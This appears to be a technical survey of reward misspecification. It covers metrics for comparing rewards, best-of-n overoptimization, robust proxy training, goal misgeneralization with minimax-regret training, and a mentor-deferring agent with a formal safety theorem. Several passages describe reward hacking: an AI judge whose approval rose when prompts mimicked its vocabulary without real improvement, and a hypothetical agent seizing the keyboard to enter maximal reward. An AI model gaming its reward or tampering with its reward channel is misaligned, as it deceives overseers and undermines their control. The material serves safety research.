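The numerical difference between a stated reward and the intended one is a poor measure of the gap between the two objectives. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a stated reward that equals the intended reward plus a constant. However large the constant is, the stated reward still ranks all options correctly.

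In an environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when three kinds of change, alone or combined, can turn one into the other:

- Multiplying every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, all these additions cancel except −Φ of the starting state, which the policy can't affect. Adding a constant is a special case.
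- Redistribution, which changes how the reward depends on the next state but not the average reward for any action. For example, a bet can pay 1 whatever happens, or 2 for heads and 0 for tails.

### STARC distances

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that ignore these changes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a version with three steps:

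1. Canonicalize. Among all rewards that differ from the given one only by potential shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Normalize. Divide it by the square root of that sum, so that its length is 1. If every entry is 0, leave it alone.
3. Measure. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The answer lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

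Suppose the news site adds a third headline, phrased as a question, and considers a second proxy, the share of visitors who stay for at least a minute. Every visitor arrives in the same situation, so potential shaping can only add a constant to the rewards, and the first step removes it by subtracting their average.

| Reward | Plain, teaser, question | Canonicalized | Normalized | Distance from informed |
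|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed (intended) | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.2, −0.2, 0 | 0.71, −0.71, 0 | 0 |
| Clicks | 0.5, 0.6, 0.55 | −0.05, 0.05, 0 | −0.71, 0.71, 0 | 1 |
| Stays a minute | 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | 0, −0.2, 0.2 | 0, −0.71, 0.71 | 0.5 |

Clicks rank the headlines in exactly the reverse order, so their distance is the largest possible. But the straight-line distance between the original numbers is 0.36 for clicks and 0.33 for staying a minute, so by that measure the two proxies look almost equally good.

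STARC distances give both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. Let d be the distance, and let the range be the difference between the best and worst intended values. For each environment and version of the distance, there are positive constants U and L with two properties. If π₂ is at least as good as π₁ by the stated reward, then

I(π₁) − I(π₂) ≤ U × range × d.

And for some pair of policies that meets this condition,

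I(π₁) − I(π₂) ≥ L × range × d.

A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties differs from a STARC distance by at most a constant factor.

In the example, 60 percent of visitors stay for a minute if everyone sees the plain headline, and the same share stay if half see the teaser and half see the question. A program that uses this share as its proxy could therefore switch from the plain headline to the even split without lowering its score. The share of informed visitors would fall from 70 to 40 percent, which is three quarters of the 0.4 range. If the proxy is clicks, switching from the plain headline to the teaser raises the score but lowers the share of informed visitors by the whole range.

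The upper bound applies only when π₂ does at least as well as π₁ by the stated reward, so a learning agent's stated regret can add to the loss. Even when the distance is 0, a stated regret of 0.01 is an intended regret of 0.04 if the intended reward is four times the stated one.

### What the distances require

Canonicalization depends on how actions change the state, but the designer doesn't need a complete description of those changes, because some versions of STARC need only samples from the environment. The designer does need the intended reward, since it is one of the two rewards being compared, so STARC distances can't be used to discover that the editors care about informing readers. The distances are therefore most useful to researchers who test a reward-learning method on a task where they chose the true reward themselves, or who want to prove that a method learns a reward close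 to the true one.

Skalse and colleagues tested their distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. Two versions had correlations of 0.856 and 0.873 with regret, compared with 0.778 for an earlier distance called EPIC.

Estimates from samples were less accurate for a simulated robot arm with continuous movements. The estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is 0. Opposite rewards had an estimated distance of 1.71. The estimates put the tested rewards in the expected order, but using the 0.90 estimate in the regret bound would suggest a large loss where none is possible.

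Designers who infer the intended reward from people's behavior must assume something about how that behavior reflects preferences. Skalse and Abate find that very mild errors in this assumption can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This is a problem for Kosoy's early theorem about learning the reward from a mentor's choices.

### Picking the best of n answers

Companies often train language models with a reward that another model has learned from human judgments. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this compresses many human concerns into a single score, which can reward an authoritative tone or attractive formatting. In a case Wahi reports, an AI judge approved the reasoning in 23.1 percent of a system's answers before the prompt was revised and 80 percent afterward. The revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary,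 but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

The simplest way to use a learned reward is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to the same question and the system returns the one with the highest score. If the model then writes one more answer and there are no ties, each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest score. The new answer therefore has the highest score with probability 1/(n + 1), and the best-of-n answer scores higher than it with probability n/(n + 1), or 99 percent for n = 99. This holds for any learned reward, even one unrelated to quality.

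For example, suppose 999 in 1,000 answers have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the learned reward for each equals its true quality. The other 1 in 1,000 is worthless but has a learned reward between 0.9 and 1.

| n | Win rate by learned reward | Chance of returning a worthless answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 91% | 1% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 99% | 10% | 0.81 |
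| 1,000 | 99.9% | 63% | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | more than 99.99% | 0.00 |

As the number of samples grows, the win rate keeps rising, but true quality rises and then collapses. The collapse comes from the single large overestimate in Buckman and colleagues' bound, which the system rarely finds with few samples but almost always finds with many.

### How fast regret can grow

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this pattern into a regret bound. Let ε² be the average squared error of the learned reward on the model's ordinary answers. The comparison is with some better policy, and C is the average factor by which that policy raises the probability of the answers it gives. If it always gives one answer that the model gives 5 percent of the time, C is 20. For rewards between 0 and 1 and large enough n, the regret of best-of-n is at most of the order

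C·ln(1/ε)/n + ε√n.

The first term shrinks as n grows, because the system is more likely to have a good answer to choose from. The second grows because the system is more likely to choose an answer whose learned reward is too high. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample, so the average squared error on the answers it returns is at most nε². The average error is at most the square root of this, ε√n.

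With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bound is about 0.25 at n = 160. At n = 10,000, the second term alone is 1, which is the most the system can lose. Huang and colleagues prove that regret itself can grow this way. For any n that isn't too small, there are problems where it is at least of order ε√n, up to logarithmic factors.

They also prove that no method of choosing among the model's answers can guarantee a regret below ¼ε√C, which is about 0.01 in the example, however much computation it uses. Best-of-n can't always come close to this limit, because its best general guarantee shrinks only as ε^(2/3). If the learned reward becomes a thousand times as accurate, that guarantee falls by a factor of 100 and the limit falls by a factor of 1,000.

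The guarantee is better if the comparison policy makes no answer more than, say, 20 times as likely as the model does. About 90 samples then limit regret to roughly 0.1 when ε is 0.01, again ignoring constants. But a designer has to know when to stop sampling, and the right number of samples can differ between questions.

### Limiting how much the system trusts the score

Huang and colleagues' remedy makes each answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. If the model gives an answer y with probability p(y) and its score is s(y), the new probability is

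p(y) × max(0, (s(y) − λ)/β).

The designer chooses β, and the system sets the threshold λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. It approximates this distribution by drawing answers one at a time and accepting each with a probability that depends on its score. Extra samples make the approximation more accurate without giving high scores more weight.

In the example with worthless answers, β = 0.05 gives a threshold of about 0.6. An answer with a score of 0.8 becomes four times as likely, and one with a score of 0.95 becomes seven times as likely. The system therefore returns a worthless answer 0.7 percent of the time, and average quality is about 0.79, however many samples it draws. Best-of-30 would do better, at 0.85, but best-of-1,000 would do much worse. Lowering β to 0.01 raises average quality to 0.84.

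With the right β, about ε/√C, this method's regret is of order ε√C, which matches the lower limit up to a constant. Designers usually know neither ε nor C. A poor choice of β weakens the guarantee, but drawing more samples can't weaken it further.

In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) add random noise to the scores before choosing the highest. The noise helps hide which human judgments the learned reward came from. The noise also keeps the win rate below 100 percent even with unlimited samples, because a slightly higher score no longer guarantees that an answer wins. If the errors in the learned reward follow a bell curve, the right amount of noise gives regret of order ε√C, but the number of samples needed can grow exponentially as the noise shrinks.

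They compared the methods using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with 4,096 samples per question. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the model's ordinary answers:

| Test | Learned reward | Best-of-n | Noise | Huang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | Oasst | −5.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| MATH (harder math) | Oasst | −5.2 | +1.3 | +1.6 |
| MMLU (math and chemistry) | Llama | −12.7 | +1.9 | +4.7 |
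| GSM8K | Llama | +7.6 | +6.9 | +7.6 |
| MATH | Llama | +10.8 | +9.1 | +10.7 |

Best-of-n did as well as the remedies or slightly better where the learned reward was accurate enough. Maximizing the same Llama reward helped on two tests but did serious harm on the third, so success on one kind of question doesn't show that a reward is safe to maximize on another. The remedies mostly prevented losses and couldn't improve results much when the reward was poor.

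### Training against every sufficiently correlated reward

A designer may not know the intended reward but may believe that the stated one, the proxy, is correlated with it. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues measure this correlation on the situations and actions that occur under a reference policy, such as current practice. They define reward hacking as occurring when maximizing the proxy earns less of the intended reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the 2022 one. The definition also uses a lower benchmark, the reference policy instead of the best policy.

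Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train an agent to do as well as possible under the worst intended reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy. On the news site, let the reference policy show the three headlines equally often. The correlation between staying a minute and being informed is then 0.5. Suppose the site knows this correlation, and also the average and spread of the intended values, but not the values themselves. Only two sets of values fit, and the site can't tell which is true:

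| Policy | Informed, if the values are 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 | Informed, if the values are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Each headline equally often | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always the plain headline | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Always the question | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Question two thirds of the time, plain one third | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Always showing the question gets the highest proxy score, 0.8, but does not guarantee any improvement over the reference policy. The mixture scores 0.73 on the proxy, but it informs 57 percent of visitors in both cases, which is the most any policy can guarantee.

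For larger problems, Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the guaranteed improvement over the reference policy. In standard deviations of the intended reward, it is

r·P − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − P²).

P is the improvement measured by the proxy, also in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the agent's behavior departs from the reference policy. Departures that don't raise the proxy score lower the guarantee. Always showing the question gives P = 1.22 and χ² = 2, so the two terms cancel and the guarantee is zero. The mixture gives P = 0.82 and χ² = 0.67, so the second term vanishes and the guarantee is 0.41 standard deviations, or about 7 percentage points.

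They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood sugar control, a tomato-watering game and a language model. In the pandemic task, for example, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, which had a large weight in the true reward. Their agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method, which subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Their agents also scored competitively on the true reward. A variant that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward used other features.

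The guarantee depends on the correlation r, which a designer can't calculate without knowing the intended reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. If the true correlation is lower than the chosen value, the agent may do worse under the intended reward than under any reward it trained against.

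The correlation also doesn't cover actions that the reference policy never takes, so the theorem applies only to policies that avoid them. Agents trained with the earlier method sometimes took such actions, partly because the program that estimated their distance from the reference policy had too little training. Training it more reduced the problem. But a proxy can match the intended reward perfectly in every situation the reference policy reaches and still be wrong in one that arises only after deployment, like the levels where Trinh and colleagues moved the coin.

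## Training for low worst-case regret

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if its reward was correct in every situation it trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order. In training, an expert bot visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too and kept receiving penalties, even though it could observe its own reward.

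In goal misgeneralization, the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that happened to earn a good score in training. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent that competently followed the wrong bot got a large negative score, while doing nothing usually earns about 0. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is an ordinary loss of ability. "Goal" here describes behavior, and the agent need not represent a goal internally.

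The same thing can happen without a reward signal. The researchers gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables in an expression and then answers. When they gave it 6 + 2, it first asked what 6 was.

The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are another case. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this failure became less likely as more training levels had the coin in a random place.

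### Why a low average is not enough

A level is one configuration of an environment, such as a maze with a piece of cheese in a particular place. Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 9,999 of 10,000 training levels. A mouse that always runs to that corner and stays there has no regret in those levels and a regret of 1 in the remaining one, so its average regret is 0.0001. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the mouse's regret is 1 every time.

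Another mouse looks for the cheese wherever it is, but gets lost in one maze in 1,000. Its average regret in training is 0.001, ten times the first mouse's. Training for the lowest average regret would therefore favor the mouse with the wrong goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. It describes the wrong goal as a second reward function. In an ordinary level, every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best by the true reward. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the wrong goal loses more than C by the true reward. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. All other levels are ordinary, and total reward is between 0 and 1.

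Suppose training finds a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. If α is at most ε, this policy may be optimal for the wrong goal in deployment and lose more than βC, measured by the true reward. With α = 0.0001, ε = 0.001, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, that loss is more than 0.72.

The theorem shows only that training can produce such a policy. Which goal an agent learns also depends on what it detects most easily and what it learned earlier. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find colored shapes in mazes. Most learned to find one object and then, in a second stage, another. Brown and Young then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first.

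Shape usually influenced the choice more than color, and crosses attracted agents most. Features of the first goal stayed attractive after the second stage, even if they no longer earned a reward. If both goals shared a feature, agents learned less about what was new in the second goal. The choices were consistent enough that one score per object correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the pairs set aside for testing.

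### Training on the largest regret

Instead of drawing levels at random, a designer can use a program, called the adversary, that looks for levels where the agent's current regret is largest. The agent trains on these levels, and the adversary searches again. The aim is a policy π that minimizes

max Reg(π, θ),

where the maximum runs over all levels θ. This is the minimax regret objective. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for it.

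An adversary that minimized the agent's reward would wall off the cheese. Doing this wouldn't help an adversary that maximizes regret, because even the best policy couldn't reach the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the reward-minimizing adversary, and for most mixes of training levels, about 80 percent of the levels it chose were unsolvable. The mice trained with it did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

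The guarantee for minimax regret assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. One policy could then be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings worst-case regret within ε of zero, the agent's regret is at most ε in each level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mix of these levels, even if nobody knows in advance what the wrong goal might be. With ε = 0.001, the mouse's average regret in deployment is at most 0.001, whatever the values of α and β.

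The proof is short because the theorem assumes the hard part, that training has found such a policy. The theorem also limits only lost reward, so an agent may still pursue a wrong goal wherever doing so loses no more than ε. If the adversary can miss the largest regret by up to η, the bound rises to ε + η, so overlooking a level with a regret of 1 can make the guarantee worthless.

Training can also stall if the agent can't see everything about its level. Suppose the class includes both versions of Kosoy's two-button panel, with value between 0 and 1. Every agent then has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of them. The adversary can keep presenting the panel, so training doesn't reward the agent for reducing its regret below 0.5 anywhere else. A mouse could miss the cheese in half of its attempts at every maze and still have the lowest possible worst-case regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for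 Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes this stagnation and proposes a refined objective.

### Experiments with mice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three kinds of maze:

| Maze | Reward | Wrong goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
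| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish usually apart |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Collecting keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and some agents trained with none or with nothing else. The researchers compared three methods:

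- Domain randomization trains on new random levels each time, so it aims for the best average.
- Prioritized level replay samples random levels, stores the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret and trains on those.
- ACCEL also stores altered copies, for instance with a wall added or the mouse starting elsewhere. In the main experiments, these edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

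Storing levels matters when the useful ones are rare. With domain randomization, the mouse sees roughly 1.6 million levels in a run of 200 million steps. If 1 in 100,000 levels is distinguishing, it sees about 16 distinguishing levels. The other methods can train the mouse on each of these many times.

The researchers estimated regret by subtracting the agent's current average score in a level from the best possible score. They either computed the best possible score exactly, which is feasible only in such simple mazes, or substituted the highest score the agent had achieved in that level.

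The reported results are average reward in 256 distinguishing levels, not the number of agents that learned the intended goal. Domain randomization needed about 10 percent distinguishing levels in training to do well with the corner and with the chests, and about 1 percent with the dish. In CoinRun, 2 percent had been enough. With fewer, the mice still did well in ordinary levels, but in distinguishing levels they ran to the corner or the dish or collected too many keys, so they had learned a wrong goal and were not simply incompetent.

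With the corner, every regret-based method did well when 1 percent of training levels were distinguishing, and some did well at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable, doing well in all three mazes even when the share was only 1 in 100,000. Replay with estimated regret was generally the least reliable of the regret-based methods. Some successful mice still had blind spots, places where they failed to reach the cheese, so training hadn't met the theorem's requirement of low regret in every level.

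More training helped domain randomization only a little. With the dish and a share of 1 in 1,000, the mice gradually stopped pursuing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. At lower shares, domain randomization still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The dish experiment was also designed to draw the mouse toward the dish. The mouse's input contained the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When the input included each position once, all methods did fairly well even with few levels that distinguished the two goals. This fits Brown and Young's finding about noticeable features and means that the advantage of regret-based training depends partly on how noticeable the wrong goal is.

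### When the adversary misses the right levels

In the keys-and-chests environment, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate the best possible score. For example, suppose a mouse could open three chests in a distinguishing level, but it wastes time on keys, usually opens one chest and has never opened more. The estimate treats the mouse's best result so far as the best possible, so estimated regret is zero when true regret is two, ignoring discounting. In an ordinary level, the same mouse usually opens two chests and has once opened three, so estimated regret is one and the adversary stores that level instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that ACCEL's flexibility made this worse, since it can fill its store with variants of levels that have high estimated regret.

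Chance can make the estimated regret too high. If a level pays 1 or 0 depending on a coin toss, the highest score so far soon reaches 1 while the average stays near 0.5. The estimated regret therefore stays near 0.5, although no policy could do better. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that such errors can lead the adversary to concentrate on uninformative levels and overlook useful ones.

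*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) replaces the highest score with the agent's own predictions. If an agent halfway through a maze expects a reward of 0.8 and ends with nothing, its estimated regret can be as high as 0.8, without a near-perfect earlier run for comparison. But an overly optimistic agent may produce high regret estimates for unsolvable levels, so the method sets the estimate to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This can also exclude solvable levels, including a distinguishing level where an agent with the wrong goal always fails.

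They also try to produce rare levels more often. The hardest levels in their mazes have a locked door across the only route, so the agent has to fetch a key first. A random generator seldom produces this arrangement, so replay fails in large mazes. Their generator learns to build each maze while the agent explores it, adding only the parts that come into view, so it can learn which additions caused the agent trouble. This method did better than earlier ones in large mazes, but the experiments tested whether agents could solve hard levels, not whether they had learned a wrong goal.

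An adversary can choose only levels that its generator can produce. ACCEL failed when the mice's training levels included no distinguishing levels and its edits couldn't create any. It succeeded when its edits could move the cheese anywhere, even though the original training levels always had the cheese in the corner. The designers had to let ACCEL change the cheese's position, but they didn't have to suspect that the mouse would prefer corners.

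The mice sometimes did better than the theorem guarantees. In one experiment, the distinguishing levels used in training placed the cheese only within a limited square around the corner. Some mice trained with regret-based methods still found the cheese when it was elsewhere in the maze, while those trained by domain randomization did badly.

### A correct reward in every level

The theorem limits regret as measured by the stated reward, so this reward has to be correct even in the rarest level. Suppose a faulty sensor in 1 of 10,000 levels rewards the mouse for sitting on a certain tile instead of reaching the cheese. Domain randomization would rarely show the mouse this level. An adversary would select it, because a mouse that goes for the cheese has high regret there under the stated reward, and the mouse would then learn to prefer the tile. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that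 reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases and suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain there.

### Situations the agent creates

Deployment has to stay within the class of training levels, but an agent can leave that class through its own actions. In a game that Shah and colleagues designed, an agent gains reward by collecting apples and loses reward when a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, each of which destroys one monster. The researchers trained an agent in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always around, and it learned to favor shields. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept favoring shields over apples.

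Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps didn't have this problem, because they had experienced a world without monsters. Minimax training on 25-step episodes would guarantee nothing about behavior after step 25, even if it reduced regret to zero in every level.

Learning after deployment can correct such a mistake, but the correction may come too late. Another agent, which kept learning in a single run without resets, earned reward for chopping down trees. The trees grew back more slowly when few were left. At first, chopping faster always earned more, and the agent got so fast that it usually cut down every tree. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave enough trees standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once all were gone, the agent still cut down the last one and could never recover.

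## A separate safety theorem: the Golden Handcuffs agent

Training for low worst-case regret needs a reward that is correct everywhere, but Ebtekar and Cohen allow for one that is wrong somewhere. Suppose people in an office type in an agent's reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent seizes the keyboard and enters 1 forever. The agent then has no regret by the reward it receives, so a regret bound can't rule this out. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore prove two theorems about an agent they call Golden Handcuffs: a capability theorem, which is a regret bound, and a safety theorem, which limits which events the agent can cause and isn't stated in terms of regret.

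### How the agent works

The agent starts with AIXI's prior over computable environments, except that its models also allow for a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent never receives −L, but it can't rule out that something new would lead to that reward.

After a long run of good rewards, this possibility makes novelty unattractive. Suppose the agent expects to keep earning 0.9 per step. A new scheme promises 1 per step, but with probability p it leads to −L forever. The scheme's expected value is

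1 − (L + 1)p,

which exceeds 0.9 only if p is below 0.1/(L + 1). With L = 0, the agent would accept almost a 10 percent chance of failure. With L = 1,000, it accepts only about one in 10,000. (In employment, golden handcuffs are benefits that make a job too good to leave.)

An agent this cautious might never discover anything better, so it has one or more mentors who explore for it. It hands over control in two cases:

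- **For safety.** A mentor takes over whenever the expected value of the agent's best plan is −1 or less. True rewards are never negative, so a value this low means that the agent sees a real danger of −L.
- **For exploration.** At step t, the agent picks a mentor at random with probability t^(−1/3) and lets that mentor act for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the agent has a 1 percent chance of doing this at step one million, and the mentor then acts for 23 steps. At step one billion, the chance is 0.1 percent and the mentor acts for 35 steps.

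The rest of the time, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward under its prior. Ebtekar and Cohen call this part of the agent the optimizing policy.

### The capability theorem

The first theorem assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models and never gives a negative reward. The agent's shortfall at each step is how much less value it can expect from then on than the best mentor could expect from the same point, or 0 if it does at least as well. Under these assumptions, the expected sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps is at most of order T^(2/3) ln T.

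It follows that for any ε above 0, the number of steps with a shortfall of ε or more grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). In this sense, regret against the best mentor is of order T^(2/3+ε). The sum of the shortfalls could grow faster, because many small shortfalls can add up even though their squares are tiny. The theorem still limits this sum to sublinear growth, about T^(5/6) ignoring logarithmic factors.

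The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. If the agent explores with probability η at each step, it explores for about ηT steps. Exploring less makes its predictions about its mentors worse, and the resulting loss grows as 1/η². With η = T^(−1/3), both quantities are T^(2/3).

Handovers for safety also become rare. If w is the prior weight of the true environment, the expected number of steps at which the value is −1 or less is at most

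L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w).

The value can be this low only if the agent gives negative rewards an average probability of at least 1/L, with less weight on later steps. No negative reward ever arrives, so each such prediction counts as evidence against the models that made it. The total evidence can't exceed ln(1/w). With L = 1,000, γ = 0.9 and a 100-bit program for the true environment, the limit is about 690,000 steps, however long the agent runs.

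As with asymptotic optimality, the comparison starts from the agent's present situation, so even with a perfect reward function, the first theorem wouldn't rule out the agent burning down its laboratory.

### When to stop reading

For the second theorem, Ebtekar and Cohen need a measure of how novel a situation is. They use stopping time complexity, an idea from the theory of computation discussed in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017). It is the amount of information needed to know when to stop reading a sequence.

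Here the sequence is the agent's history, written in bits. A program reads it one bit at a time and must halt at a particular point without reading past it. The stopping complexity of that point is the length of the shortest program that does this. "Stop the first time the reactor door opens" is a short program if doors are easy to recognize. An uneventful moment has no such description, so the program may have to count the bits up to it.

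Few moments can have a low stopping complexity, because each program halts at most once in a given history. For example, at most 1,024 moments can have a stopping complexity of 10 bits or less. Stopping at the 738th opening of the door takes a longer program than stopping at the first, because the program has to contain the number 738.

Some moments count as novel even though nothing unusual has happened. For example, the trillionth bit of the history is easy to describe, so it has a low stopping complexity, and the agent may hand control to a mentor there for no useful reason.

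### The safety theorem

Let E be an event that a program can recognize from the agent's history and latest action, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant C such that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C),

the optimizing policy never triggers E before a mentor does. The constant depends on the programming language but not on the event. The guarantee has no probability of failure and holds from the first step. The designer also doesn't have to describe E to the agent. If E is "the agent has just disabled its off-switch", the designer needs only an upper limit on how long a program for recognizing it would be.

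The proof uses models in which E leads to disaster:

1. Take the agent's ordinary models and a program that halts when E first occurs. Combine them into models that behave as usual until the program halts and then give −L forever. This adds only a fixed number of bits, c, to the length of the two parts.
2. Until E occurs, the new models make the same predictions as the old ones, so no evidence can count against them. When E occurs, the agent therefore gives a probability of at least 2^(−K(E)−c) to receiving −L forever.
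3. Otherwise the agent receives at most 1 per step, so the value of an action that triggers E is at most 1 − (L + 1) × 2^(−K(E)−c).
4. If L is large enough, this is −1 or less. If another action has a higher value than −1, the optimizing policy prefers it. If none does, a mentor takes over.

If K(E) is 20 bits and c is 0, the probability of disaster after E is at least one in 1,048,576. With L at about 2.1 million, the value of triggering E is at most 1 − 2 = −1.

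These threats resemble the one that Leike and Hutter used to keep AIXI on a single lever, but they come from AIXI's ordinary prior instead of a contrived one and apply to every simple event that hasn't happened yet. Each is very unlikely, but a large L is enough to deter the agent.

A mentor who triggers E once can end the protection. If L is exactly 2^(K(E)+C), the theorem doesn't prevent the optimizing policy from triggering E the second time. A larger L extends the guarantee, because the optimizing policy can trigger E for the nth time only if

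n × (log₂(n + 1))² > L/2^(K(E)+C).

If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the mentors must be responsible for at least the first 36 occurrences.

The event can also be "the agent takes an action that no mentor would ever take". If short programs describe the mentors completely, a moderate L rules this out. No short program completely describes a person, so ruling it out with human mentors would require an enormous L.

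### What a larger L costs

Safety requires a large L, but the capability theorem's limit on the sum of squared shortfalls includes terms proportional to L²T^(2/3). That sum can't exceed T anyway, because each squared shortfall is at most 1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem is therefore informative only if L²T^(2/3) is less than T, so T must exceed L⁶.

| Length of the shortest program for E | L needed for safety | Steps before the regret bound is informative |
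|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 32 | 1 billion |
| 10 bits | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 20 bits | 1 million | 10³⁶ |
| 30 bits | 1 billion | 10⁵⁴ |

Each extra bit doubles L and multiplies the required number of steps by 64. At a billion steps per second, 10³⁶ steps would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ years. A program that recognizes a person's death in a video would be far longer than 20 bits.

These figures come from the bound, and the agent may match its mentors much sooner. But the factor L² reflects how sensitive the agent is to small prediction errors. If L is a million, an error of one in a million in the predicted probability of disaster changes an action's expected value by about 1, the whole range of true rewards. The proof has to allow for such errors leading the agent to a worse plan. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments are needed to find out whether designers can balance safety and performance well enough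 for real tasks.

For a 20-bit event, then, the safety guarantee is useful immediately, but the performance guarantee is useless for any realistic run. An agent that always handed control to its mentors would also never trigger E before they did. The limit on the number of safety handovers also grows with L, so raising L from 1,000 to a million raises the earlier limit from 690,000 steps to 690 million.

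### Judging plans by their worst case

Golden Handcuffs develops an earlier design from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent ranks its models by probability and keeps the most likely ones until they cover a share β of the total probability. It then judges each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts.

True rewards in this design are always above 0. For each event E that can be computed within certain limits on time and memory, one of the agent's models matches the true environment until E occurs and gives a reward of 0 forever afterward. As long as the agent keeps this model, any plan that begins by triggering E has a worst case of 0. The agent therefore prefers any plan with a better worst case, and defers to its mentor if there is none. It also defers, more or less at random, when the mentor might earn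 much more than the agent's own plan guarantees.

Let w be the prior probability of the model in which E ends all reward. The agent never triggers E before its mentor does, with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/w.

If w is one in two million, for example, reducing the chance of failure to 1 percent requires a β of about 0.999999995. The agent then has to plan for nearly every model it hasn't ruled out. The prior probability of the true environment limits w, but Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control could make that probability large.

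The Golden Handcuffs agent averages over all its models instead of using the worst-case one, and relies on −L to make unlikely disasters affect the average. This removes the chance of failure from the safety theorem. It also gives the regret bound a rate, whereas the 2020 agent matches its mentor only in the limit.

The older agent can still do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.5. In the long run, the agent picks the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Both actions are familiar, so pessimism about new events doesn't prevent this.

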